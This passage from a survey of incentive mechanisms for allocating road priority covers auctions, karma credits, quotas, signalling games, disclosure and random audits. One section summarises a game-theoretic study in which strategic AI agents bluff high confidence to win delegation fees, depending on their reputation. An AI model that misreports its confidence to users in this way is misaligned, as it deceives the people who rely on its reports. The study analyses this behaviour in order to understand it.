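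Partial refunds are still possible. Suppose three vehicles with needs of 2, 5 and 9 compete for one place. The third vehicle passes and pays 5, the harm to the vehicle that would otherwise have gone. The manager can refund each vehicle a third of the price that the other two would have generated without it, which is the lower of their two reports. The refunds are then 5/3, 2/3 and 2/3, which return 3 of the 5 units, and no vehicle can raise its own refund by misreporting. More elaborate formulas return more, but *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2014) points out that, by the Green-Laffont theorem, none can guarantee a full refund in every case.

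A different limit appears when agents can refuse to take part. Suppose the law gives one vehicle the right of way and the other has to buy it. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that if the two ranges of possible need overlap, no rule without an outside subsidy can secure every worthwhile exchange while keeping both sides willing to take part. If each need is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, the best unsubsidised rule that both will accept transfers priority only when the buyer's need exceeds the owner's by at least 2.5, which achieves 84 per cent of the possible gain. *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (2013) describes the same conflict in designing rules for self-interested controllers.

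The problem eases if nobody owns the right of way at the start. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) warns that expected-externality payments may leave some agents unwilling to take part, but it also cites a 1987 proof that all the aims are compatible when a single object is to be allocated, provided the parties' initial claims to it are not too unequal. A coin toss gives the two vehicles equal claims, so a designer who wants vehicles to trade priority has a reason not to assign it to one road in advance.

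### When one vehicle knows another's need

So far, each vehicle has known its own need. If a vehicle's need depends on something that only another vehicle knows, the VCG rule can fail to make truthful reporting worthwhile.

Suppose vehicle A has a need of 4 and has just passed a drawbridge that vehicle B must cross. B's need is 10 if the bridge is about to open, because waiting would leave it stuck for a long time, and 1 otherwise. Only A saw the bridge. If A reports that the bridge is about to open, B goes first and A suffers 4 from waiting. If A says nothing, the manager puts B's need at 1, so A goes first and pays 1. A saves 3 by concealing the fact, and B suffers 10.

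Under the VCG rule, vehicles reported truthfully because none could influence the price it faced. Here, A's report changes the estimate of B's need, and therefore the price A pays. The manager could instead charge A afterwards for the harm B actually suffered, which would make concealment cost 10. But the manager would then have to rely on B to report that harm, and B would have a reason to exaggerate if it received the money and no particular reason to be accurate if it didn't.

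### Auctions at intersections

Traffic poses a further problem because new vehicles keep arriving. A car that goes first delays the cars already waiting and some that have not arrived yet. Rey, Levin and Dixit (2020) designed a payment that covers both kinds of delay in *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions*.

Only the car at the front of each lane bids. It bids once, by declaring what an hour of delay would cost it, and cars then cross in descending order of bids. Each car pays the delay cost it can expect to cause other users. Calculating this requires knowing how often cars arrive and how their delay costs are distributed, and Rey and colleagues assume the intersection manager can learn both by observation.

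In one example, an intersection has three lanes and delay costs range from $5 to $10 an hour. A car with a delay cost of $7 an hour finds one higher bidder and one lower bidder ahead of it in the other lanes. If it bids honestly, it can expect to wait 1.25 seconds and pay 0.45 cents, for a total cost of 0.69 cents including the delay. If it bid the minimum, it would pay nothing but could expect to wait 4.12 seconds, at a cost of 0.80 cents. Overbidding would not help either, because the car would move ahead of others whose time is worth more than its own and have to pay for that time at their rate.

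Rey and colleagues simulated a million users at a four-lane intersection and compared their rule with a static VCG auction, which charges users only for delaying cars already present. Because the static charge left out delays to later arrivals, priority was too cheap, and users with high delay costs could lower their total cost by declaring even higher ones. Under Rey and colleagues' rule, honest bids gave users the lowest average total cost in almost all cases.

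That result depended on accurate traffic estimates. When one lane was five times as busy as another, a version of the rule that used the average arrival rate kept bids honest only in the lane whose traffic matched the average. A version that tracked each lane separately kept bids honest in every lane, but its calculation took just under 0.1 seconds per user with four lanes and more than 1,000 seconds with eight.

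Under this rule, cars further back cannot bid, so a car carrying a patient must wait until those in front have left. Low bidders can wait a very long time in heavy traffic. The manager keeps the payments.

Rey and colleagues list six earlier schemes, none of which allowed for later arrivals. Only two made honest bidding optimal even with a fixed set of participants, one of them an auction by Sayin and colleagues. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (Vasirani and Ossowski, 2012) describes an auction for combinations of space and time inside the intersection, in which each winner pays its own bid. A vehicle that bids the full amount that winning is worth to it gains nothing if it wins, so it does better to guess the lowest bid that would still win.

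In simulations of that auction, high bidders crossed faster, but the average delay was longer than under first come, first served. *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (2024) explains that one large bid can beat several smaller ones, so one vehicle crosses while the others have to slow down and try again. An auction can therefore reduce the total cost of delay even if it increases the average delay, but only if the bids reflect real need.

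Later work takes different approaches. *GAMEOPT+* (2024) extends an earlier proof of truthful bidding from one vehicle on each arm of an intersection to moving traffic in which low-priority vehicles can block high-priority ones. In *Metering traffic flows for perimeter control through auction-based signalling using connected vehicles* (2025), users raise their bids as they wait, following an "impatience function". The design assumes that the value of each user's time is known, so it does not address whether users would report it truthfully.

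### Whether bids measure need or wealth

All these calculations assumed that a unit of harm is worth the same amount of money to everyone. Suppose instead that a rich owner would pay €20 to avoid one unit of harm and a poor owner €1.50. If the rich owner is on an ordinary trip, where waiting causes 1 unit of harm, and the poor owner is on the way to hospital, where it causes 10, their honest bids are €20 and €15. The VCG rule works as designed and lets the rich owner go first, so the harm is 10 instead of 1 even though neither owner lied.

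In *Pay for intersection priority*, Lin and Jabari (2020) raise this objection and add that ordinary auctions take money from road users and give it to an operator. They propose instead that vehicles that gain time pay those that lose it. The controller estimates how each group would fare without an agreement and divides the gain from agreeing equally. If a coin toss would otherwise decide who crosses first, a high-need vehicle would pay a low-need one 2.75, and each would be 2.25 better off than with the toss.

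Lin and Jabari report that their scheme discourages cheating, but Rey and colleagues note that it has no formal proof. Because all the money stays among the vehicles, the Green-Laffont theorem implies that honesty could not be a dominant strategy across a wide range of needs if the scheme always picked the order with the least reported harm. Direct payments also don't change who waits, so the poor owner would receive compensation but still reach the hospital late.

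In *Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies*, Santos, Fernández and colleagues (2024) examine Vasirani and Ossowski's auction under Spanish law. They argue that roads are public property which everyone has an equal right to use, so a crossing that admits only paying vehicles would be unlawful unless there were a free alternative route. They propose free passage after a set wait, a maximum price, and discounts based on income or type of vehicle. Emergency vehicles would go first without paying.

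Some of these changes weaken the incentive to be honest. If the VCG price at the crossing were capped at 1, a low-need vehicle would face an expected cost of 1.0 whether it lied or not. With a cap of 0.5, its expected cost would be 0.55 if it lied and 0.8 if it was honest. A cap above 1 would still deter lying in this example. Discounts give people a reason to misreport their income or disability instead of their urgency. The manager can check such facts more easily than a claim about today's trip, but it would need records to do so. Other designers avoid money and give every user an equal allowance of credits to spend on priority.

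### Costly signals of need in biology

Biologists face a similar problem in explaining how a chick can honestly signal hunger to its parent when a well-fed chick would also like more food. Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals are honest because they are costly. John Maynard Smith illustrated the idea with the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after an English soldier and poet who, according to legend, gave his water to another wounded man whose need was greater.

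*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes a game between a parent and a child. The child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. It can stay silent or send a signal, which lowers its chance of survival by *c*. The parent then either keeps a resource or gives it to the child, which lowers the parent's chance of survival by *d*. If the child receives nothing, its chance of survival falls by *a* if it is needy and by a smaller amount, *b*, if it is healthy. Because the two are related, each values the other's survival at a fraction *k* of its own.

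A needy child gains a − kd by getting the resource, and a healthy one gains b − kd. Honest signalling is stable if the cost of the signal lies between these two values, because signalling is then worthwhile only for the needy child. Similarly, the flat fee at the crossing must lie between the 0.5 that a low-need vehicle saves by claiming priority and the 5 that a high-need vehicle saves.

Honest signals can still leave both parent and child worse off than no signals at all. Let a = 0.8, b = 0.3, d = 0.2 and k = 0.5, and suppose half of all children are needy. The signal must then cost at least 0.2 to stay honest. At that cost, the child's average payoff, including its stake in the parent's survival, is 1.2, and the parent's is 1.275. If no child ever signals and the parent always gives, the payoffs are 1.4 and 1.3. The parent sometimes feeds a healthy child unnecessarily, but this wastes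 less than the signals would.

Whether a costly claim is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the information improves the decision. At the original crossing, it improves the decision a great deal because high need is ten times low need. If high need were only 2, the pair would lose 1.24 under honest reporting with a fee of 0.5, slightly more than the 1.2 they would lose with a coin toss. Returning the fee would remove the loss it causes. But if a claim instead requires something that nobody else receives, such as wasted battery power or an unnecessary detour, there is nothing to return.

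Kane and Zollman also asked how often honest signalling would evolve. They generated 1,000 versions of the game in which honest signalling was stable and started each from 1,000 random populations. Honest signalling was a fairly unlikely result, and in almost half of the versions very few starting populations led to it. When signals reduced the sender's payoff too little to guarantee honesty, populations more often reached a partly honest outcome. This outcome also dominated when signals with small and large payoff reductions were both available.

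In the partly honest outcome, needy children always signal, healthy ones sometimes do, and parents respond to only some signals. If one child in ten is needy, the signal cost is 0.1 and the other numbers stay the same, four in nine healthy children signal and parents respond to half of all signals. Despite the false signals, a signal still doubles the probability that a child is needy, from 10 to 20 per cent.

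In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had learning software agents play the game. In most cases, the agents settled on giving the resource without any signal. But the child's state stayed the same throughout each set of runs, so the parent could not learn anything new from a signal. The experiment supports the point that silence can be better than signalling, but it provides little evidence about agents whose need changes from one encounter to the next.

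Biologists have also come to doubt that honest signals have to be costly. *One problem, too many solutions* (Számadó, Czégel and Zachar, 2019) shows that the classic prediction of costly begging holds only if the cost of a signal does not depend on the condition of the chick that sends it. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* finds that an honest signal can have any cost at equilibrium, or even benefit the sender. Honesty requires only that a false signal cost the sender more than the sender gains from it. At the crossing, penalizing only false claims could therefore keep vehicles honest without burdening those in real need, provided that someone could find out which claims were false.

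## Theory: rationed claims and reputation in repeated encounters

If each vehicle can make only a limited number of claims, nobody has to work out which ones are false. A vehicle passes through thousands of crossings, so a rule can make it give up priority it may want later in exchange for priority today. Guo and Hörner, who study how to allocate goods without money, describe this link between present and future decisions as the only way left to get honest reports from agents with private needs.

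### A quota on claims

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) proposes a simple version. The agents face the same kind of decision many times, and each must report each level of need as often as it is expected to occur. High need arises on a fifth of trips at the crossing, so each vehicle would report "high" on 20 of its next 100 trips and "low" on the other 80. The rest of the rule stays the same.

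A false claim still saves a low-need vehicle 0.5 units of harm, but it may now leave the vehicle without a claim for a later trip on which a claim would save 5 units. The vehicle does best by claiming on every high-need trip while its claims last, and on a low-need trip only when it has as many claims as trips left.

Chance prevents this from working perfectly. The number of high-need trips in 100 averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, so about one vehicle in four will have fewer than 16 or more than 24. A vehicle with 24 high-need trips must report "low" on four of them. One with 16 has four spare claims, which it will use on ordinary trips. The expected harm is 1.50 per encounter, compared with 1.36 under full honesty and 2.8 under a coin toss.

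| Trips covered by the quota | Claims allowed | Trips with high need but no claim left | Expected harm per encounter | Benefit of honest reports preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4.8% | 1.79 | 70% |
| 100 | 20 | 1.6% | 1.50 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.5% | 1.41 | 97% |

Jackson and Sonnenschein proved a much more general result. As the number of decisions n grows, the share on which the quota forces a lie shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and every equilibrium approaches the outcome that honest reports would produce. An agent that is as truthful as its quota allows gets close to its full benefit whatever the others do. With three or more agents, a group could coordinate its reports against someone else, so the rule tests for suspicious correlations and replaces the group's reports with random ones. The theorem still holds after Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in a *Comment on Jackson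 and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosened a bound in the definition of approximate truthfulness.

A longer quota period also requires more patience. Suppose a vehicle gives each encounter 97 per cent of the weight of the one before. A claim saved for an urgent trip 100 encounters away is worth only 0.24 to it now, so it does better to lie today and gain 0.5. The designer can shorten the period, but then random variation in the number of urgent trips does more harm.

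The designer must also know how common high need is. If a fifth of trips are urgent, the expected harm over a long period is 2.08 when the quota allows claims on a tenth of trips and 1.54 when it allows claims on three-tenths. A quota that is too generous does less damage here than one that is too strict, because a false claim takes priority from a high-need vehicle only when the two vehicles meet.

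Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, measured both kinds of error and showed that no other rule without payments can guarantee a smaller error. In their example, a regulator sets a quota for a doctor who prescribes one of three medicines to each of 200 patients. On average, at most 10 per cent of the patients get the wrong medicine because of chance. If the doctor has many patients and the quota understates the need for one medicine by one percentage point, fewer than 2 per cent get the wrong medicine. The error can exceed one point because one forced lie may lead to another. At a crossing with three levels of need, a vehicle that ran out of "high" reports would call an urgent trip "medium", and might then have to call a medium trip "low".

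### How karma works

A quota gives every vehicle the same number of claims, and unused ones expire. Karma is a non-tradable credit that a vehicle spends to go first and earns by letting others go first. Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, designed it for pairs of cars that meet at a crossing and will probably never meet again. A driver who gives way can't expect that stranger to return the favour, but karma lets any other driver return it.

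Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, set out the following steps:

1. Each vehicle has a balance of whole karma points. Say that A has 10 points and low need, and B has 8 points and high need.
2. Both submit sealed bids, which can't exceed their balances. A bids 1 and B bids 5.
3. The higher bidder goes first and pays its bid, and a coin settles ties. B crosses and its balance falls to 3.
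4. The five points go either directly to A or into a pool that the system shares out among all vehicles. The total in circulation stays the same.

Points have no use outside the system, so their value comes only from the delays they can prevent later. If B expects each point to save it half a unit of harm in future, it would spend up to 20 points to avoid a delay that would cause 10 units of harm, but only 2 to avoid one that would cause 1. A bid therefore depends on the vehicle's balance and expected future trips as well as its present need. Elokda and colleagues accept that karma is not incentive compatible in the usual sense, but argue that it doesn't have to be, as long as the vehicle with the greater need usually bids more.

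### What karma achieves in equilibrium

Elokda and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists for any average balance. In it, no agent gains by changing how it bids, and the distribution of balances across the population stays constant. They left open whether the equilibrium is unique and whether agents would learn to reach it.

They then computed equilibria for agents whose need, as at the crossing, is 1 on ordinary trips and 10 on urgent ones. But only a tenth of these agents' trips are urgent, and the agents often know one trip ahead that an urgent one is coming. With an average balance of 10, agents bid sparingly and bid more when their need is high. If they are short of karma and expect an urgent trip next, they bid nothing to save for it.

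Elokda and colleagues simulated 200 such agents over 1,000 encounters each. When the agents gave the future substantial weight, karma reduced harm almost as much as a controller that knew every agent's need and always served the greater one. Karma also spread access and harm much more evenly than the controller did, because agents who had often given way had enough karma to go first later.

These results depend heavily on how patient the agents are. An agent that cares only about the present bids its whole balance every time. If winners pay losers directly, all the karma ends up with one agent at a time, and a coin toss decides encounters among the rest. Sharing payments among everyone prevents this and preserves some turn-taking. Agents with unlimited patience, which weigh the distant future as heavily as the present, bid a single point when their need is high and nothing otherwise. This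 reduces harm well, but access becomes very uneven, and many agents have no karma when they need it.

When half the agents were patient and half were not, the patient ones built up larger karma balances and went first somewhat more often. A small tax on karma, equal to 0.005 times the square of the balance, removed the gap. The tax takes half a point from a balance of 10 and eight points from a balance of 40, and the system shares the proceeds equally.

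An equilibrium result gives an honest vehicle little protection if the others bid erratically, so some researchers have looked for guarantees that hold whatever the others do. In *Online Resource Sharing* (2025), each agent receives its whole budget of credits at the start, and only the winner of each round pays. *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (2025) cites an earlier proof that an agent in such an auction can secure half of its ideal benefit with a suitable fixed bid. But if all agents follow such a strategy, they are not in equilibrium, so each may have a reason to abandon it. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) describes a different rule, under which one simple strategy gives a guarantee as strong as any then known and is also an equilibrium when the rounds continue indefinitely.

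*A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) returns to a fixed rule in which winners pay their bids in credits. The price of anarchy is the best achievable total benefit divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. A bound of 1.283 means that self-interested bidding loses at most about 22 per cent of the best achievable total.

### Lending and recouping

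Credits can also record how much of a shared resource each agent has lent. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) considers agents that each contribute to a common pool, such as research groups sharing computers. In one example, three agents each contribute one unit per round for three rounds. The first two want two units every round, while the third wants six in the last round and none before. A standard rule divides each round's pool as evenly as demand permits, without counting what the third agent lent earlier, so the first two agents get four units each in total and the third gets only one.

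Zahedi and Freeman's rule, LendRecoup, gives an agent one credit for each unit it lends and takes one away for each unit it borrows. In each round, an agent has priority for as many units as it contributed, plus its credits or minus its debts. By the third round, the third agent has two credits and the others owe one each, so the third agent gets the whole pool. All three agents finish with three units.

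This creates a reason to understate need. In another of their examples, an agent that wants one unit in the first round receives four useful units over five rounds if it reports honestly. If it claims to want nothing, it goes without at first but earns a credit that later raises its total to 4.5. Zahedi and Freeman proved that no rule can treat agents alike, repay lenders in this way, leave no useful resource idle and always make honesty the best policy. Under LendRecoup, though, a lie never brings an agent more in the round when the agent tells it, so only an agent that plans ahead can profit from lying.

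They tested the rule on records of computing demand from a Google cluster, with 50 agents and 500 rounds. No agent did worse than it would have using only its own contribution. Under two earlier rules that favour agents with low past allocations, about 36 per cent did worse, although the worst-off lost only about 4 per cent. They treated the recorded demands as honest reports, so the simulation tested fairness but not whether agents would lie.

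Agents can similarly distort rules that learn from past reports. In *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025) found that when a planner adjusts prices after every round, agents inflate or withhold demand to shift later prices. Part of their remedy is to hold prices fixed for several rounds at a time.

### Reputation as a restraint on false reports

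Quotas and karma limit how often a vehicle gets priority, without anyone having to judge its character. Reputation depends on what others come to believe about the vehicle. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models reputation with a user who must decide whether to pay an AI agent to do a task or do it herself at greater cost. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. Some agents always report honestly, while others want to earn as much in fees as they can. The user doesn't know which kind she faces or how able the agent is, and she sees whether it succeeds only if she delegates.

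In the two-round version, strategic agents never report honestly in any equilibrium where their reports affect their earnings. If they did, the user would blame bad luck for any failure that followed a confident report. Bluffing would then carry no penalty, so the agent would bluff.

How often the agent bluffs depends on its reputation. Suppose the user delegates only after a confident report. If her trust would survive one failure, the agent always claims high confidence. If one failure would destroy her trust, the agent bluffs every time only when the ratio of the current fee's weight to the next fee's exceeds the chance that the bluff will fail. For example, if a bluff has an 85 per cent chance of failing, the agent bluffs every time when today's fee matters to it more than 85 per cent as much as tomorrow's, and some of the time otherwise. If the user is so suspicious that a confident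 report loses her trust whatever the outcome, the agent bluffs every time only if the current fee matters more to it than the next one.

An agent may bluff only some of the time because a single failure could make the user stop trusting it. In that case, it bluffs more often the more honest and able the user believes it to be, because she is then more likely to blame a failure on bad luck.

Arghal and colleagues also found equilibria in which the agent hides its confidence. This can benefit the agent only if the user treats a low-confidence report as at least as good a sign as a high-confidence one. Honest agents report high confidence on easy tasks, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest. An agent that hides its confidence on some tasks also exaggerates it on some hard ones.

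The model applies only partly to claims of need. A bluffing agent that takes on a task may visibly fail, but a car that falsely claims an emergency drives on, and the driver who gave way never learns whether there was a patient inside. Reputation therefore doesn't restrain the car unless someone checks its claim. Arghal and colleagues' argument against honesty is even stronger here, since a false claim leaves no failure to explain.

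If other drivers could see a vehicle's history, they could judge it by how often it claims high need, and would soon identify one that always does. But an honest vehicle that averages 20 urgent trips in 100 has 25 or more about 13 per cent of the time, so a vehicle that adds five false claims to its usual 20 would be hard to distinguish from an honest one that had more urgent trips than usual. If other drivers stopped believing any vehicle with more than 20 claims, reputation would work as a quota.

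### Strangers, new identities and rare emergencies

Karma can work between vehicles that meet only once, as long as both will keep meeting others and the same records cover all of them. Problems arise when a vehicle is about to leave the system. A tourist on the last day of a car rental has no use for leftover karma or unused claims, so they will bid the maximum even for an ordinary trip to the airport.

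A vehicle that can return under a new name has the same freedom. At the crossing, an owner with five identities would have 100 claims for 100 trips and could report high need every time. The owner's expected harm would fall from 0.68 to 0.28 per encounter if the others remained honest. Karma has this weakness too if every newcomer receives a starting balance. Starting newcomers at zero removes the reward for a new identity, but then a genuine newcomer can't bid for priority in an emergency. Censi and colleagues suggest keeping karma balances at public blockchain addresses. Anyone can create many such addresses, so the system would have to tie each balance to something scarce, such as a vehicle registration.

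Rationed claims also work poorly for rare emergencies. Suppose that on one trip in 10,000, waiting would cause 1,000 units of harm. If the vehicle could report only "high" or "low", it would report "high" if it had a claim left. It would still have to wait one time in ten, because a fifth of the vehicles it meets also report "high" and a coin toss settles those ties. The designer could add a third report, "catastrophic", but a vehicle would need it only 0.01 times in 100 trips on average, which Jackson and Sonnenschein's basic rule rounds to zero. If the designer instead gave every vehicle one such claim per 100 trips, about 99% of those claims would be false.

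Karma lets a vehicle express greater urgency by bidding more, but only up to its balance. A vehicle that has just spent karma on an urgent trip could lose to a commuter with a large balance. Saving enough for an emergency that may never happen would mean giving way on many trips that matter.

### Persistently high need

Quotas and karma make each vehicle choose which of its own trips to prioritize, so they reveal little about whose trips matter more overall. Suppose a car takes a patient to hospital on all of its next 100 trips. With 20 claims, it goes first about half the time, like every other vehicle, and suffers 500 units of harm, the same as if a coin toss decided who went first. If the other vehicles knew its need, it would suffer 100.

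Karma can put agents who often have high need at a disadvantage. Elokda and colleagues added a group, a tenth of the population, whose need was high half the time instead of a tenth of the time. These agents went first in 43.6 per cent of their encounters, compared with 50.7 per cent for the others. An all-knowing controller would have let the high-need agents go first in 68 per cent. The system shares out karma equally, so every agent can spend the same amount in the long run, and those who often need to bid high win less often.

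Elokda and colleagues present this as fair because nobody gets more than others by claiming to be in a permanent hurry. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) defends the underlying standard, which is to maximise the product of the agents' long-run benefits instead of their sum. Multiplying all of one agent's needs by ten leaves the best allocation under this standard unchanged, so an agent gains nothing from constant exaggeration or from constant real need. The standard makes sense if there is no sound way to compare one person's urgency with another's, but that view is hard to defend when one person needs dialysis and another dislikes queues.

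Quotas have a related problem when urgent trips come in clusters, for example during a month of daily treatment. A car could use up its claims in three weeks even if its need over the year were average. Ball and Kattwinkel note that other researchers have designed rules for needs that persist from one encounter to the next. These rules can reject a history of reports that would be improbable from an honest agent, but they require precise knowledge of how needs normally develop.

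Karma's designers could let people use the same karma for several resources, an option in Elokda and colleagues' later paper. A household could then earn karma by giving way on electricity and spend it on the road. That helps people whose needs are high in one area and low in another. The system could allocate extra karma each month to someone whose needs are high in both, but then every owner would have a reason to claim to be in the same position.

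## Theory: evidence, audits and cross-checks

When an owner claims a permanent medical need, a karma system could require a letter from a dialysis clinic. If only patients can get such a letter, the claim becomes a verifiable disclosure, a report backed by evidence that an agent in different circumstances could not produce. Unlike quotas and karma, evidence can show that one agent's need is greater than another's.

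### Why silence can reveal low need

Suppose every high-need vehicle at the crossing can show confirmation from a hospital that is expecting its patient, and no low-need vehicle can obtain one. If the manager gives priority to vehicles with a confirmation, every high-need vehicle will show one, so a vehicle that shows nothing must have low need. The expected harm is 1.36, the same as under full honesty, with no need for fees or rationed claims.

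Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, developed this argument for sellers who know more about a product than buyers do. Economists call it unravelling, because one type of agent after another does better by disclosing than by staying silent. In a simple example, each vehicle's need is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and every vehicle can prove its need. If all of them stay silent, the manager can only assume the average, 5.5. Vehicles with a need of 6 or more then gain by showing proof. The average among those still silent falls to 3, so vehicles with needs of 4 and 5 show proof as well. The average falls to 2, then to 1.5, until only vehicles with a need of 1 have no reason to show proof.

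In Milgrom's model, a salesman can report or conceal each piece of data but cannot misreport it. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", assuming that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The same approach works for reports that are true but incomplete. If a car proves that its passenger has a hospital appointment but omits the time, a sceptical manager assumes that the appointment is hours away.

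The argument requires that disclosure is free, that the manager can tell when a vehicle is withholding information, and that the manager draws the right conclusion from silence. If a naive manager kept assuming a need of 5.5 for silent vehicles, those with needs of 1 to 5 would never disclose. Experiments have tested how sceptical human listeners are.

The sender must also know what the audience wants. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) considers senders who are unsure. For example, a rescue drone that proves its battery is nearly empty will move up the queue at a charging station, but a dispatcher who sees this proof may give the drone's next job to another drone.

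### Vehicles without proof

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold forecasts whose release would not harm the business. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that, in such cases, sellers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for sellers who have nothing to show.

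Suppose 20 per cent of vehicles have high need, and only 70 per cent of those hold proof. The silent vehicles are then the 80 per cent with low need and the 6 per cent with high need but no proof, so a silent vehicle has high need with probability 0.06/0.86, or about 7 per cent. The manager is right to put vehicles with proof first, but it will sometimes pass over a vehicle with high need.

| Vehicle | Expected harm with a coin toss | Expected harm if 70% of high-need vehicles hold proof |
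|---|---|---|
| High need, with proof | 5 | 0.7 |
| High need, without proof | 5 | 5.7 |
| Low need | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Both vehicles together, average encounter | 2.8 | 1.79 |

The overall gain is exactly 70 per cent of the gain from full honesty. In this example, that percentage always equals the percentage of high-need vehicles with proof. But high-need vehicles without proof do worse than if the manager had ignored evidence. If the people in them mostly lack a regular doctor or a recent car, the system helps people with proof partly by making those without it worse off.

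With more levels of need, some vehicles that hold proof will not show it. Suppose needs again run from 1 to 10 and 70 per cent of vehicles at each level hold proof. Vehicles with proof of a need of 5 or more show it. The rest stay silent, and their average need is 4.05, so a vehicle with a need of 4 does slightly better by staying silent than by proving its need.

### Evidence that narrows the possible lies

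Evidence often rules out large lies but not small ones. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies agents whose true situation limits what they can report. Suppose a charging station ranks drones' need as 1, 2 or 3 and wants to admit those with needs of 2 and 3. A battery check exposes a drone that overstates its need by two levels, but not one that overstates it by one.

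If the station admits every drone that reports at least 2, drones with a need of 1 will report 2 and get in. If it admits only drones that report 3, drones with a need of 2 will report 3 and get in, but drones with a need of 1 can't exaggerate that much. The second rule admits the right drones even though some of them lie, and no rule under which all drones are honest can do the same.

When any agent can send any message, economists rely on the revelation principle, which says that a mechanism in which agents report honestly can reproduce the outcome of any other mechanism. Green and Laffont identified the condition under which the principle still holds when reports can be partly verified. Their condition fails when type 1 can pass as type 2 and type 2 can pass as type 3, but type 1 cannot pass as type 3. Singh and Wittman (2001) argue that the condition may be too restrictive and study mechanisms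 that do not depend on truthful reports. A designer who knows how much agents can exaggerate may do better to raise the threshold than to require honesty.

Agents can also choose which evidence to collect. If a passenger monitor gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, a car that takes ten readings and shows only the worst has a 40 per cent chance of showing an alarm for a healthy passenger. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one test and can then run others in private. The sender does worse than if it could rule out extra tests, provided that selective reporting could help it and the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests it can run. Honest cars would therefore benefit from a device that records every reading.

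### Random audits

A manager that cannot demand proof from everyone can still check some claims afterwards. Suppose it audits a share p of all high-need claims and imposes a penalty F, measured in units of harm, on each false one. A false claim saves a low-need vehicle 0.5 and costs it pF on average. Lying therefore does not pay if

pF ≥ 0.5.

A penalty of 5 is enough if the manager checks one claim in ten, and a penalty of 50 is enough if it checks one in a hundred. Honest vehicles pay nothing, unlike under the flat fee. Vehicles make 0.4 high-need claims per encounter, so if each check costs 1 unit and the manager checks a tenth of claims, checking adds 0.04 per encounter, for a total cost of 1.36 + 0.04 = 1.40. Researchers have tried a similar combination of audits and penalties in scoring language models.

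Honest mistakes are a reason not to check very rarely and punish very harshly, although the formula suggests that the manager could save money that way. If each vehicle misjudges its need one time in ten, about 31 per cent of honest high-need claims are wrong, because low-need trips are much more common. Deterring lies then requires a pF of about 0.64, since a vehicle that judges its need to be low might be mistaken and so has slightly more to gain from claiming high need. Honest vehicles that report high need lose an average of 0.20 per claim in expected penalties. This is small compared with the 3.6 they save by claiming, but if the manager checks only one claim in a thousand, an honest vehicle whose claim is checked and found wrong faces a penalty of 640.

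The manager also has to keep checking even when it finds no exaggeration. If audits work, nearly every check confirms the claim, and a manager looking to cut costs may conclude that checks are unnecessary. Once vehicles notice that the checks have stopped, they will start to exaggerate.

### When penalties are limited

Large penalties are often impossible. A tourist may have left the country by the time the manager discovers the lie, and a small delivery firm can go bankrupt. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) models a principal who awards a prize, later learns the truth about the winner and can destroy only a fraction of the winner's gain. One example is an agency that funds disaster aid and can bar a dishonest organisation from future grants.

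If the highest claim always wins and need can take any value in a range, every agent makes the maximum claim despite the penalty for lying. Agents with low need have almost no chance of winning honestly, so they risk little by exaggerating. Once they do, agents with medium need have to exaggerate too, and then so do those with high need.

The principal can prevent this by giving low claims a better chance of winning. If the penalty destroys a fraction c of the prize, an honest low claim must win at least 1 − c times as often as a high one. At the crossing, the manager can do this by sometimes letting a vehicle that reports "low" go ahead of one that reports "high". The table covers the case where the manager always discovers the truth afterwards.

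| Share of the liar's gain that the penalty can remove | Chance that "high" goes ahead of "low" | Expected harm per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.80 |
| 20% | 62% | 2.46 |
| 50% | 92% | 1.60 |
| 56% or more | 100% | 1.36 |

More competition makes the problem worse. If five vehicles want the same place, an honest low-need vehicle gets it 8 per cent of the time and a lying one 67 per cent. The manager could always put high claims first only if the penalty removed at least 88 per cent of the liar's gain.

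For large groups, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk found that the best rule is a shortlist. Everyone who claims a value above a threshold goes on it, along with some of the others, and the principal draws the winner at random. Beyond a certain number of candidates, adding more brings no further benefit. The rule does not distinguish urgent claims from extremely urgent ones, because any extra reward for the highest claim would encourage agents to lie.

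### When checks are expensive

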